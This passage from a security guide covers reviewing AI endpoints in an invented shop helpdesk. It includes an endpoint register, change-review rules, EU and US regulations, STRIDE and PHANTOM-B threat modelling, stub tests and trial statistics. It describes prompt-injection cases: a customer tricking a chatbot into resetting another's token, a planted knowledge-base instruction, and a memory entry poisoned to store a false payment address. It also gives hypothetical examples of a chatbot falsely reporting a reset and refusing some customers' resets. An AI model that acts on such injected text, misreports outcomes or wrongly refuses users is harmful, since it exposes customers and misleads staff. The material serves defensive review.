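| Tools | Reset an access token | None | Search notes; issue a refund |
| Credentials | Service account that works for every customer | Database account that can add notes to any ticket | Service account that can read all notes and refund any order |
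| Output destinations | Customer's browser; account system | Notes on the sender's ticket | Staff member's browser; payment system |
| Stored state | Chat history for 30 days; system prompt in the code | System prompt in the code | System prompt in the orders database |
| Spending cap | $0.50 per customer and $200 in total per day | $5 per day | None |
| Logs | Messages and tool calls, 90 days | Errors only | Tool calls, one year |
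| Last review | 12 May 2026 | Never | 3 June 2026 |

Some problems are visible before any detailed review. C has no spending cap, and nobody has reviewed B, perhaps because it has no tools. If a strange note appeared on a ticket, B's logs wouldn't show which email produced it.

The credentials field should name an account but not contain its password or key. The register would also be useful to an attacker, so only the people who need it should be able to read it.

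A reviewer can use the register to work out an endpoint's excess authority. The writers field lists most of the writers, W(e). Stored state can add others, because anyone who can change a system prompt or saved memory can put text in the model's context. For C, that includes every account with write access to the prompt's table in the orders database.

The capabilities C(e) come from four fields: data read, tools, credentials and output destinations. EchoLeak showed that the tools field alone isn't enough. The credentials field gives the widest possible reach, but the model's reach may be narrower. For example, B's database account can add a note to any ticket, but ordinary code chooses the ticket and the model controls only the wording.

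A(w), what each writer may already do, comes from the product's permission rules and isn't in the register. The register should use the same names for groups of people as those rules do, so a reviewer can compare the two directly.

For B, this gives one pair: (email sender, write the text of a ticket note). For C, it gives at least two:

- (email sender, read any ticket note)
- (email sender, refund any order)

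If the writers field for C contained only support staff, both pairs would disappear, because staff are allowed to read notes and issue refunds. The writers field is probably the hardest to fill in correctly, since C's code mentions ticket notes but not emails. The reviewer has to trace the text in each source back to the people who wrote it.

The other fields are easier to fill in but still useful. The owner can answer questions and switch the endpoint off, the model and version show who a provider's change affects, and the logs let investigators work out what happened after an incident.

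### Lists that companies may already keep

Several existing kinds of inventory already include some of the information needed to record AI endpoints. *Improper Inventory Management*, the ninth entry in OWASP's 2023 list of API security risks (API9:2023), advises companies to record the environment, version and intended network access of every machine that hosts an API. It also advises them to record which outside services exchange data with it and how sensitive that data is.

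OWASP's example is a social network that limited how often someone could guess a six-digit password-reset code. The limit was in a separate component, and a beta version of the API ran without it, so a researcher could guess the code for any account. Likewise, if the shop has a test version of A that can reach real accounts, that version needs its own entry in the endpoint register, because it may lack the controls that protect the live chatbot. But an inventory of API hosts would not give B its own entry or record whose text ends up in a model's context.

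A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), widely adopted formats include SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and OWASP's CycloneDX. Both now have fields for AI, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that adoption is limited, partly because keeping the lists current takes manual work. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, July 2026) describes practical tools for producing standard AI bills of materials as scarce.

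OWASP has one such tool. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), the tool takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and collects the model's public description, licence and configuration in a CycloneDX file. It collects nothing about the product that uses the model, so if A and C ran the same Hugging Face model, they would get the same file, even though only C can issue refunds.

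Government guidance published in 2026 asks for more. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, in seven groups:

- the document itself
- the whole system
- its models
- its datasets
- its infrastructure
- its security
- its performance

The guidance's entries for the whole system include a description of data flows, with input and output endpoints, outside APIs and communication between agents. A careful author could put much of the endpoint register there. But the guidance doesn't cover which credential the model's tools use or who can write to each source. The working group considered adding a system's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may handle it differently.

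CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published with agencies from other countries, covers software in general. Australia's cybersecurity centre notes in its copy (ASD's ACSC, 2026) that AI systems and cloud software may need additional elements.

A bill of materials is most useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a component. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects it to speed up the response to vulnerabilities. The shop could check its bill of materials for the faulty component, then use the register to see what an attacker could do at each endpoint that depends on that component.

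NIST describes another kind of inventory in the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. An entry may contain documentation, plans for handling incidents, descriptions of the data, links to source code and the names of people to contact. NIST prefers companies to list all their AI systems, but accepts a list of only the high-risk ones as a minimum. Listing only those would be a poor choice here, because a company would have to judge each system's risk before recording the facts that determine it, and the shop might well leave B out.

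The closest match to the register is in the draft by Megas and colleagues, which recommends an inventory of models, APIs, keys, agents and data, together with their integrations and permissions. Oddly, this advice is for companies that use AI to defend against attacks. The neighbouring column, on securing AI systems, says that standard practices apply. Companies would do better to use the longer list for both purposes.

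The draft may still change. NIST held working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page, is still reviewing comments. The "SI" in the new name stands for "Super Intelligence".

| Register field | OWASP API inventory | G7 bill of materials | NIST playbook | NIST draft profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Not requested | Producer of the system | People to contact | Not requested |
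| Model and version | API version only | Yes, in detail | Model documentation | Models |
| Writers | Who should have network access | Sources of data, but not who can write to them | Not requested | Not requested |
| Data read | Data exchanged with outside services | Data flows | Descriptions of data | Data |
| Tools | Connected services | Outside APIs and other tools | Not requested | APIs and integrations |
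| Credentials | Method of authentication | Access controls in general | Not requested | Keys and permissions |
| Output destinations | Outside services that receive data | Data flows | Not requested | Integrations |
| Spending cap | Limits on requests | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |

A company that already keeps one of these inventories can add the missing fields instead of starting again, beginning with the writers.

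## When a review is needed and how much it should cover

According to the register, C was last reviewed on 3 June 2026. If the shop has since connected C to another tool or switched its model, nobody has reviewed the version that staff now use. Repeating the whole review after every edit would be safe but would take far too much work, so a team has to decide in advance which changes require a review and how much each review should cover.

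### Changes that reopen a review

Most of the changes in the table alter an endpoint's list of excess-authority pairs. Editing the system prompt or changing the model normally doesn't alter that list, but it can make an attack succeed more often. After either of these changes, the reviewer can keep the earlier work on permissions and repeat the attack tests.

| Change | How it alters the exposure | What to review again |
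|---|---|---|
| New AI endpoint | Brings its own writers, tools, credentials and outputs | Everything, starting with a register entry |
| New tool | Every existing writer may gain a way to use it | The tool's permission checks, against each writer |
| New data source or writer | More people can put text in the context, and the model may have more to leak | The new writer, against everything the model can do |
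| Stored memory | Text from one session can affect later ones | Who can add, see and delete memories |
| Human approval removed | The model's output alone now sets off the action | Every pair that the approval used to block |
| Broader credential | Existing tools reach more accounts or records | What each tool can now reach |
| Edited system prompt | A rule may disappear, or the model may react differently | Attack tests, and any rule that people relied on |
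| New model version | The same attack may work more or less often | Attack tests for the whole endpoint |

The risk of adding a new data source is easy to underestimate because the developer who adds it may never open the risky code. Suppose the shop lets C read product reviews so that staff can see what customers complain about. Anyone who can post a review may now be able to reach the refund tool, even though nobody has edited that tool.

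*Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) gives an invented example of the same mistake. A team thoroughly tests its support chatbot's message box and scans its answers for private data. After launch, an attacker who can edit the chatbot's knowledge base adds a document with a hidden instruction, and the chatbot gives sensitive identifiers to the next person who asks a plausible question. The chatbot had passed every test, but the test plan didn't include the documents in its knowledge base.

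An attack on an AI assistant's stored memory may not cause harm until long afterward. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a malicious web page that uses cross-site request forgery, another old web vulnerability, to make a logged-in user's browser send a request to the assistant's memory. The request saves a false payment address as a verified one. Nothing visible happens until the user asks for payment details, perhaps weeks later, and the assistant retrieves the false address. The saved text need not contain any instruction, so a detector for injected instructions could easily miss it. The researchers constructed this case by analogy and didn't test it, but it is a good reason to review how memories get saved as well as what the model does with them.

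A settings change can remove an approval step, for example when a manager tires of confirming refunds and turns on automatic approval. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers this case by requiring threat modelling to address the risks from any new or updated setting, at any stage of a system's life. It also requires companies that use human oversight to control a risk to verify and maintain the measures that support that oversight.

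Edits to a system prompt range from a friendlier greeting to the removal of a security rule. The stricter prompt in TicketOracle stopped every direct attack, so shortening such a prompt later to save money could allow those attacks to succeed again. ETSI recommends an audit log of prompt changes. Bahmad describes running a saved set of tests on every new prompt and model version before release, which takes so little effort that nobody has to argue about whether an edit was important.

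A new model version needs the widest retest. TicketOracle's direct attacks on the same application succeeded 40 times out of 40 with one model and never with two others, so earlier test results apply only to the model tested. An upgrade may well help, since Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success against newer models with techniques similar to those in the older SQL study by Pedro and colleagues. But a company may also move to a cheaper model, and a provider can switch the model itself, as Google planned to do with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

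ETSI recommends that developers help their customers prepare for model changes, for example by offering early access and versioned APIs. The shop should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record when that version will be withdrawn. It should also check what else the new model can do, because ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions they don't need, such as image input in a text-only product.

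How much review an endpoint needs after a model change depends on what prevents harmful actions. A short retest is enough if ordinary code would block every harmful action whatever the model generated. But if the endpoint relies on the model to refuse, changing the model in effect replaces the endpoint's main defence with one its owner knows very little about.

### A rule for depth

Include Security compares an AI component to a web browser, because both let a user operate the logic behind them. Testers should therefore exercise everything the application lets the model do, and the time they need depends on what the model can reach. A chatbot with minimal access may need fewer hours than an ordinary estimate, while one with access to customers' accounts may need more.

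This is sensible, but a team that looked only at the model's reach would give B almost no time, despite the danger from its notes. Include Security's approach covers this risk because it treats model output as untrusted, but a rule for setting hours has to account for that risk too.

A team could use these steps:

1. List the endpoint's excess authority as it would be if the controls failed, including harm that its output could do elsewhere. If the list is empty, a light review is enough.
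2. For each pair, decide whether the shop could fully undo the result. It can restore a deleted note from a backup, but it can't take back a leaked document.
3. Decide whose data the pair exposes or changes.
4. Check whether a deterministic control would prevent the harm whatever the model generated. Count the control only after somebody has tested it.

The answers give a depth for each pair:

| | A tested control covers the pair | No tested control covers it |
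|---|---|---|
| The shop can undo it, and it affects nobody else's data | Light | Standard |
| The shop can't undo it, or it affects someone else's data | Standard | Deep |

In a light review, the reviewer checks the register entry, reads the code that calls the model and runs the saved attack tests. A standard review adds direct tests of each control and follows the output to every place it goes. A deep review adds a threat modelling session and time for a tester to attack the endpoint by hand, through each writer's route. Because an attacker needs only one pair, the reviewer uses the worst pair to set the depth for the whole endpoint.

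| | A: customer chatbot | B: email summariser | C: staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst pair | (customer, reset another customer's token) | (email sender, write the text of a ticket note), if the text can contain a script | (email sender, refund any order) |
| Can the shop undo it? | No, if the customer has already used the new token | No, if the script has already used the staff member's login | Often not, once the money has left |
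| Whose data or money? | Another customer's | Anyone's whose records that staff member can open | The shop's |
| Tested control | None | Unknown; the ticket page may encode notes | None; the £50 limit is only in the prompt |
| Depth | Deep | Deep until somebody tests the page, then standard | Deep |
| Main scope | Token API, service account, editing rights for help articles | Ticket page, code that chooses the ticket, missing logs | Refund code, note search, text from emails, write access to the prompt, links in answers, spending cap |

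A rule that sends all three endpoints for a deep review is still useful because it also identifies small tasks that would reduce the depth needed. A tester could check the ticket page's encoding in about an hour, and if the encoding works, B needs only a standard review. If A used the customer's own credential, the tester could confirm that the API refuses to reset anyone else's token, and A would also need only a standard review. Most of the remaining time could then go to C.

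For example, if the shop has five days for testing, it might give half a day to B, one day to A after the repair, and three and a half days to C. This split is a guess, since Include Security gives no figures, and the team should adjust it as it learns more. If two days of testing C revealed nothing new and A's permission check failed, it would be better to spend the next day on A.

A control may also cover only part of a pair. If the shop moved C's £50 limit from the prompt into the refund code, an attacker could no longer get one large refund but could still try for 40 refunds of £49, totalling £1,960. The shop would also need a limit on the daily total, or a confirmation screen outside the chat that shows the staff member the order and the amount.

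The rule has two weaknesses. First, it depends on an accurate register. If C's entry left out email senders, C would get a light review even though it can do the most damage. Second, the rule misses accidental errors. Staff may refund any order, so the list has no pair to cover a case where a staff member asks for one refund and the model picks the wrong order. A team should therefore give at least a standard review to any endpoint that can do something irreversible.

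### What the shop reviews and what it leaves to the provider

When the shop calls a provider's model through an API, it can review almost everything around the model, including the calling code, prompts, retrieval, tools, credentials, output handling and logs. A Microsoft training unit, *Implement application security best practices for AI enabled applications*, advises code reviewers to examine how an application builds prompts, routes tool calls and retrieves data. It recommends adding these parts to a company's existing security work instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. A company can follow that advice and still keep a separate register entry for each endpoint, because the same team can do all the reviews.

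The provider trains the model and runs the servers it uses. The shop usually can't inspect either, so its reviewer has to rely on the provider's documents and on tests from outside. The split changes with the way the shop obtains the model:

| Part | Provider's API | Model on the shop's own servers | Feature in a purchased product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling code and prompts | Shop | Shop | Vendor |
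| Retrieval, tools and credentials | Shop | Shop | Vendor builds them; shop chooses which accounts and files to connect |
| Output handling | Shop | Shop | Vendor, until the shop copies the output elsewhere |
| Logs | Shop for its own calls; provider for its servers | Shop | Vendor; shop may get a copy |
| Server that runs the model | Provider | Shop | Vendor or its supplier |
| Original training | Provider | Whoever released the model | Vendor or its supplier |

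ETSI divides the work by role. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a system operator deploys and maintains it. One organisation can be both. The shop is probably both for its helpdesk, since it wrote the code around the model and runs it. Google is the developer of the model.

If the shop moved B to an open model on its own server, its reviewer would have to add the server's login, network access and updates to the scope. The reviewer should also check that the model file is the one its developer released. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the file) for this check. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it.

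Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the shop's own examples, also brings the training data into scope. If the shop fine-tuned A's model on old support tickets, the customers who wrote them would have influenced the model before any conversation began, and the model might repeat one customer's details to another. In the earlier notation, the tickets' authors join the writers W(e), and whatever the model can reproduce from the tickets joins its capabilities C(e). A permission check on the ticket database wouldn't help, because the model can repeat what it learned without access to the database.

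The reviewer would therefore have to ask where the tickets came from, who removed personal details and whether the training happened in a separate environment. ETSI treats the shop as a developer of the model because the shop adapted it. ETSI also notes that an operator that changes a system can become its "provider" under the EU AI Act, a role with its own legal duties.

The shop can't see most of the code behind the "ask your documents" button. Bahmad points out that what a team can check depends on whether it owns the whole system, calls another company's API or uses an embedded product. ETSI requires a due diligence assessment of an external provider and recommends getting assurance that outside companies can handle the risks they are responsible for. The shop can still decide which folders the button may read and who may add documents to them. If the vendor can't explain what else the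 model can do, the shop can leave the button off.

### What standards and laws require after a change

Formal rules differ in how they treat a changed system, and several leave the most important decision to the company. ETSI's standard comes closest to requiring a review automatically. David C cites TS 104 223, the version published in April 2025. ETSI adopted its successor, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

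The standard is voluntary, but a company that wants to conform has to follow each provision that uses "shall". One of these requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. Another requires operators to test a system before deploying it. A new model or endpoint would therefore need testing. But ETSI only recommends treating a "major" update as a new version with a fresh round of security tests, and it doesn't define "major". It also doesn't specify which evaluations to re-run, so a company could test a new model without the helpdesk's tools and never find out how it behaves with them.

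The EU AI Act is stricter but covers fewer products. According to Bahmad's summary, Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist adversarial inputs, poisoned data or models, and attacks on confidentiality. A system that screens job applicants, like the one in David C's example of a CV with hidden text, is probably high-risk, but the shop's helpdesk probably isn't.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to give companies more time to comply. It was published on 24 July, a few days before these requirements would have taken effect. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the recruitment system. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in other products.

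*Article 43*, on the European Commission's site, requires a high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the law, to undergo a new one after a "substantial modification". Under *Recital 128*, on the same site, this includes a change of intended purpose or a change that may affect compliance, such as new software architecture. Changes that a system makes by continuing to learn don't count if the provider planned and assessed them in advance. Swapping the model doesn't automatically require a new assessment, but a new model could easily affect Article 15's requirements, so a company that skipped the assessment would need good evidence that nothing relevant had changed.

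The EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) uses the same phrase for a wider range of products. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission guidance adopted on 27 July, explains that the law covers software supplied for people to run themselves, but usually not software they only use remotely. It therefore probably doesn't cover the shop's web helpdesk, but it could cover a phone app with the chatbot built in, along with any of the shop's own server code that the app needs to work. Companies have had to report serious incidents and exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

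Under the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), an update of any size is a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risk or affects its compliance. The March draft gives the example of a small feature, a "remember me" option that stores login tokens on a user's device. It counts because the manufacturer had not considered that someone might steal the tokens. Adding group chat to a messaging app doesn't count if the manufacturer had assessed the risks and designed the safeguards from the start.

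The draft suggests checking whether an update creates new ways for a threat to reach the product, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. Stored memory could create a new way in, a refund tool could make a new attack possible, and a different model could change the likelihood of known attacks. Any of these would be a reason to reassess the risk, but the shop would need a new conformity assessment only if it found risks that its original assessment hadn't covered. This encourages manufacturers to think ahead, but also tempts them to list every feature they might ever add. The draft limits this by expecting them to have assessed the risks and put suitable safeguards in place.

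A new assessment under the CRA can focus on the parts that changed and reuse earlier tests for the rest. The draft guidance would have required manufacturers to bring a product sold before December 2027 into full compliance after a substantial modification, but Orrick's summary of the adopted text describes no such duty. The guidance isn't binding, but cyberresilienceact.eu expects national authorities to use it as their reference (*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

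FedRAMP is the programme through which US government agencies approve cloud services. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), published in February, announced that companies could notify the government of significant changes instead of asking for approval. A significant change is one that is "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", according to the definition quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Companies could adopt the current rules from 4 July, and those with existing certifications must follow them from 1 January 2027, with some grace periods.

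FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) classifies adding models to an approved AI service as an "adaptive" change, as long as it doesn't expose federal customers' data to new services. The company has to notify its customers within ten business days after finishing. A new AI capability is "transformative" if it affects federal data in a different way, for example by involving a new outside service or training on that data. The company then has to give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards. FedRAMP also recommends an outside review where security decisions need human judgement.

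Under FedRAMP, only a change in the service's certification class automatically requires a new assessment. After an adaptive change, FedRAMP expects companies to check the service's functions and secure configuration, and to record how they classified the change. Still, a company could replace a model that refused every attack with one that refused none, and its customers might not hear about it until two weeks later.

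OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard and AI Testing Guide are voluntary, so the company decides unless a contract or internal policy refers to them. The standard can help a team choose which parts of a review to repeat. Bahmad lists chapters on user input, model output, stored memory and agents' actions, so a team that added memory to C could start with the memory chapter.

The table applies all these rules to two changes, on the assumption that each rule covers the helpdesk:

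| Rules | Newer model from the same provider for A | First refund tool for C |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Re-run evaluations; full security tests recommended if the update is major | Address the new risks in the threat model and limit the tool's permissions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment if the change may affect compliance | New assessment likely if C's purpose has changed |
| CRA | Reassess the risk; new assessment only if it exceeds what the original covered | New assessment likely unless the original covered refunds |
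| FedRAMP | Notify afterwards; no automatic new assessment | Probably notify in advance; no automatic new assessment |
| OWASP | Company decides | Company decides |

The CRA result for refunds follows from another example in the Commission's draft, where a dashboard that only displayed data from machines gains the ability to control the machines. The Commission counts that as a substantial modification because the product's purpose has changed. C would change in much the same way if it had previously only answered questions about tickets.

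## How to review one endpoint: diagram, threats and tests

Endpoint A, the customer chatbot, is due a deep review because a customer can use it to reset another customer's token. Like the review of the order form, this one begins with a data flow diagram. For a token reset, the arrows on it are:

1. Browser to server: the customer's message and login cookie.
2. Storage to server: chat history and help articles.
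3. Server to model: the full context.
4. Model to server: an answer, or a reset request with an account number.
5. Server to account API: the reset request, under the shared service account.
6. API to server to model: the new token.
7. Model to server to browser: an answer that contains the new token.

The reviewer marks a trust boundary between the browser and the server, another between the server and the API, and a third around the help articles, because the employees who edit them have no access to customers' accounts. The reviewer also marks a boundary on each side of the model. For text going into the model (flows 3 and 6), the reviewer asks who wrote each part and whether any of it should stay secret. For text coming out (flows 4 and 7), the reviewer asks which ordinary code checks it before anything acts on it. A single box labelled "AI chat" would hide the step from flow 4 to flow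 5, where A has no check.

The diagram already shows a second flaw, which is that the new token passes through the model. The token therefore goes to Google and stays in the chat history for 30 days and in the tool-call logs for 90. Anyone who can read those records can use the token until the next reset. The API could instead return only a success status to the model, and the web page could show the token to the customer outside the chat.

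### Two lists of threats

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat, and Shostack says threat modellers have relied on it for over 25 years. The reviewer considers how each kind could happen in each part of the diagram.

| STRIDE threat | Meaning | Example at endpoint A |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A thief uses a stolen login cookie to chat as the customer |
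| Tampering | Changing data or code improperly | An employee plants an instruction in a help article |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove who did it | A customer denies asking for a reset, and the API's log shows only the chatbot's service account |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone who shouldn't have it | A support engineer finds new tokens in the chat logs |
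| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Someone with 400 accounts spends $0.50 on each and uses up the chatbot's $200 daily cap |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond one's own | Eve resets Bob's token |

Not every threat applies to every part. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi apply all six threats to a process (a part that does something with data), but only spoofing and repudiation to an outside party. Tampering, repudiation, disclosure and denial of service apply to a data store, and the same threats except repudiation apply to a data flow. Their diagram of a hospital assistant has five outside parties, seven processes, four data stores and 33 flows, which makes 167 combinations of part and threat. For lack of space, they published their analysis of only four of the 49 parts.

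Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram, like the diagram of A, has a boundary for whatever enters or leaves the model. They drew the model as a process because the hospital would run it on its own servers, and they say they would have drawn a provider's API as an outside party. If the shop's reviewer followed that rule for A, four of the six threats would no longer be listed for the model, including tampering, where they put prompt injection. It is safer to draw the model as a process whoever runs it, because the shop acts on its output.

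Shostack designed PHANTOM-B as a companion to STRIDE and released it in July 2026. STRIDE still covers the whole system, and PHANTOM-B covers only the parts that call a model. PHANTOM-B lists eight threats.

| PHANTOM-B threat | Meaning | Example at endpoint A |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the context makes the model act against the developer's or user's intent | Eve tells the chatbot that Bob asked for a reset |
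| Hallucination | Output that conflicts with the facts | The chatbot tells a customer that a reset worked when the API had returned an error |
| Anthropomorphization | People treat the model as a thinking being | The developers expect the model to obey a rule as a conscientious employee would |
| Non-explainability | Nobody can explain why the model produced an output | After a disputed reset, the logs show which account the model chose but not why |
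| Training issues | Bad training data, by accident or by an attacker's design | The shop can't inspect what Google trained the model on |
| Over-reliance | People accept output without enough checking because it saves effort | The model picks the account number and no code checks it |
| Missing security engineering | The team skipped ordinary security work | The API has no permission check |
| Biases | Output is systematically skewed | The chatbot wrongly refuses more resets for customers who write in broken English |

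A reviewer would find Eve's attack with either list. With STRIDE, the reviewer would find it by asking what the API lets the chatbot do. With PHANTOM-B, three threats lead to it: prompt injection, over-reliance and missing security engineering. This overlap doesn't matter much, because Shostack wants reviewers to use the threats to find problems, not to classify them.

A reviewer using STRIDE finds the spending attack, the unhelpful API log and the stolen cookie. PHANTOM-B covers these problems only under "missing security engineering", which Shostack calls a catch-all. A reviewer who wasn't already thinking of them could read that heading and miss all three.

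With PHANTOM-B, a reviewer can find failures that need no attacker, such as the false message about a reset. A customer whose token had been stolen would read that message and believe that the thief no longer had access. A reviewer using only STRIDE could easily miss this failure, because no one has spoofed or tampered with anything. One fix is to have ordinary code generate the message from the API's response.

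Anthropomorphization probably explains A's main flaw, though it is an odd entry in a list of threats because it describes the team's thinking and not the system. The developers told the model to reset only the caller's own token and counted that instruction as a permission check. The same instruction would be a reasonable precaution with a new employee. Shostack also wonders whether telling a model not to do something could make it more likely to do it, but TicketOracle's stricter prompt made the model less likely to comply with direct attacks.

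The shop can do little about training issues except choose its model carefully. Shostack cites research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. Another team may be responsible for handling biases, but a customer who can't reset a stolen token has a security problem whatever the cause.

Neither method comes with evidence that reviewers who use it find more flaws. Nagaraja and Bahsi demonstrate STRIDE on one unbuilt design. Shostack reports no evaluation and suggests that teams try PHANTOM-B for themselves, which is reasonable because it takes little time to learn. A proper test would give several teams the same design with known flaws, have some use STRIDE alone and others use both lists, and count the flaws each team found.

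### Three other methods

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, proposes a simpler approach, treating the model itself as a potential attacker. The reviewer lists everything the model can reach and asks whether the shop would give it to a hostile stranger. Any internal API that the model can call counts as public, so it needs its own login and permission checks. For A, the reviewer can find the missing check in the account API this way without having to imagine what Eve might type.

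The approach works less well for harm that doesn't depend on access. For example, it wouldn't draw attention to the false message about a reset. nccdavid argues from a general architecture with a model, two APIs and a data server, and reports no trial of the method. But the UK's NCSC gave much the same advice nearly two years later.

nccdavid also recommends giving testers the system prompt, the architecture documents and a chance to question the developers, instead of making them work from outside. Models respond slowly and inconsistently, so a tester without this information can spend days guessing what a developer could explain in a minute.

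A second method is to have a model draft the threat list to save the reviewer time. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes a tool that would collect a product's design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, retrieve the relevant parts and generate a new threat model from them. It would then check the new model's format, run tests on its content and give it a health score. If the developers added a component, the tool would produce a new version for people to review.

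That was a plan, and there is little evidence for it. Jedrzejewski and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of one simple application and asked for a threat model. ChatGPT mentioned two well-known threat lists and asked which to follow, and whether to cover the whole system or one component. The researchers don't report how many threats it found or missed, and they point out that the field has no agreed measure of a good threat model. They had not yet carried out their main evaluation, with an industrial partner.

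Current models are far more capable, so the idea is worth testing again. The shop could easily do this by asking a model for a draft after its own reviewers have finished and checking what the draft adds. Asking the model first is riskier because people tend to accept a draft that looks complete. Shostack tells of a student who called a model's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

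The third method puts numbers on the threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, draw attack-defence trees, which have the attacker's goal at the top, the steps that lead to it below, and defences attached to the steps they obstruct. They then score each step with CVSS, the industry's 0-to-10 scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. The part of CVSS that measures how easy an attack is has the formula

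E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The four factors stand for where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether another person has to do something. The tree uses the easiest step if an attacker can choose between several, and the hardest if the attacker needs all of them. The harm counts only once, at the top of the tree.

In A, Eve wants Bob's token. She needs an ordinary account and then a message that works. She can do both over the internet, without special conditions or anyone's help, which gives E = 2.84. One serious kind of harm adds 3.60, and CVSS rounds the total of 6.44 up to 6.5, a medium score.

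Nagaraja and Bahsi tried the method on a design for a healthcare assistant, without building or attacking it. They took most of their numbers from published vulnerabilities in other products that seemed comparable. Of the 15 attack routes they assessed, 13 scored exactly 7.5, so the scores barely help a team decide which to fix first. They attribute this to their assumptions, chiefly that most attackers can easily reach the system over a network, and say that the change in scores after adding defences matters more.

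Those changes are more informative. For prompt injection in their design:

| Defences added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Protect one way of reaching the prompt | 6.5 |
| Add guardrails around the prompt | 5.9 |
| Protect every way of reaching the prompt | 5.3 |
| Protect every way, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions | 5.3 |

The last defence leaves the score unchanged because the score depends on the hardest step, and another step was already as hard. Knowing this could keep a team from adding two defences where one is enough. But a defence in these trees only makes a step harder, so the method has no good way to represent a control that blocks a route completely. If the account API checked Eve's own credential, no message to the chatbot could get her Bob's token, and a slightly lower score would badly understate the improvement.

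STRIDE, PHANTOM-B and nccdavid's question about access are probably enough for an endpoint as small as A. The trees would be more useful to a team with a large system and a fixed budget to divide among many defences.

### Testing with a stub

To test what happens if the model does what an attacker wants, the tester replaces it with a stub, a few lines of code that return a reply chosen in advance. The rest of the product is the same as it will be at release, but uses test accounts. The tester logs in as Eve and has the stub return the replies an attacker would most want.

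| What the stub returns | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A reset request with Bob's account number | Bob's token stays the same |
| A reset request for Eve's own account | The page asks Eve to confirm outside the chat before anything changes |
| A request for a tool that A doesn't have, such as refunds | The server rejects it |
| A badly formed request, or one with extra fields | The server rejects all of it and doesn't carry out part of it |
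| An answer that contains a script | The browser shows it as text |
| An answer with an image hosted on an outside website | The browser doesn't load it, so no data leaves in the address |
| Another tool request every time, without end | The server stops after a fixed number of calls |

Endpoint A fails the first test because the API carries out any request from the service account. The tester doesn't need to craft a clever message, and the result is the same on every run. The developers can add the tests to the automatic checks that run before each release, and switching models won't change the results because the tests don't use a model. In the TicketOracle application that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built, a stub that requested the internal address would have exposed the flaw in one run, even for a team using one of the two models on which every attack failed.

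The tester has to put the stub where the model's reply arrives. If the stub goes in after the code that reads and checks the reply, the test skips that code. The tests cover only the replies that someone thought to include, and the team has to update the tests when an endpoint gets a new tool or credential.

Some harm comes entirely from the text a model returns, such as a false statement about delivery times. A stub can return that statement, but ordinary code won't detect that it is false. A stub also can't show how likely the real model is to repeat its system prompt to a customer. At endpoint C, a refund an attacker wants can look exactly like one a staff member asked for. The server will accept both unless a person has to approve them, so the stub test shows that the reviewer needs to examine that approval step.

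### Attacking the real model

For the remaining risks, the tester has to attack the real model and count how often it fails. A few clean results prove very little. Suppose an attack fails ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is 25.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten clean trials therefore leave open a success rate as high as 25.9%. After n clean trials, the upper limit is

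p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Clean trials | Highest success rate they leave open | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | 10% |

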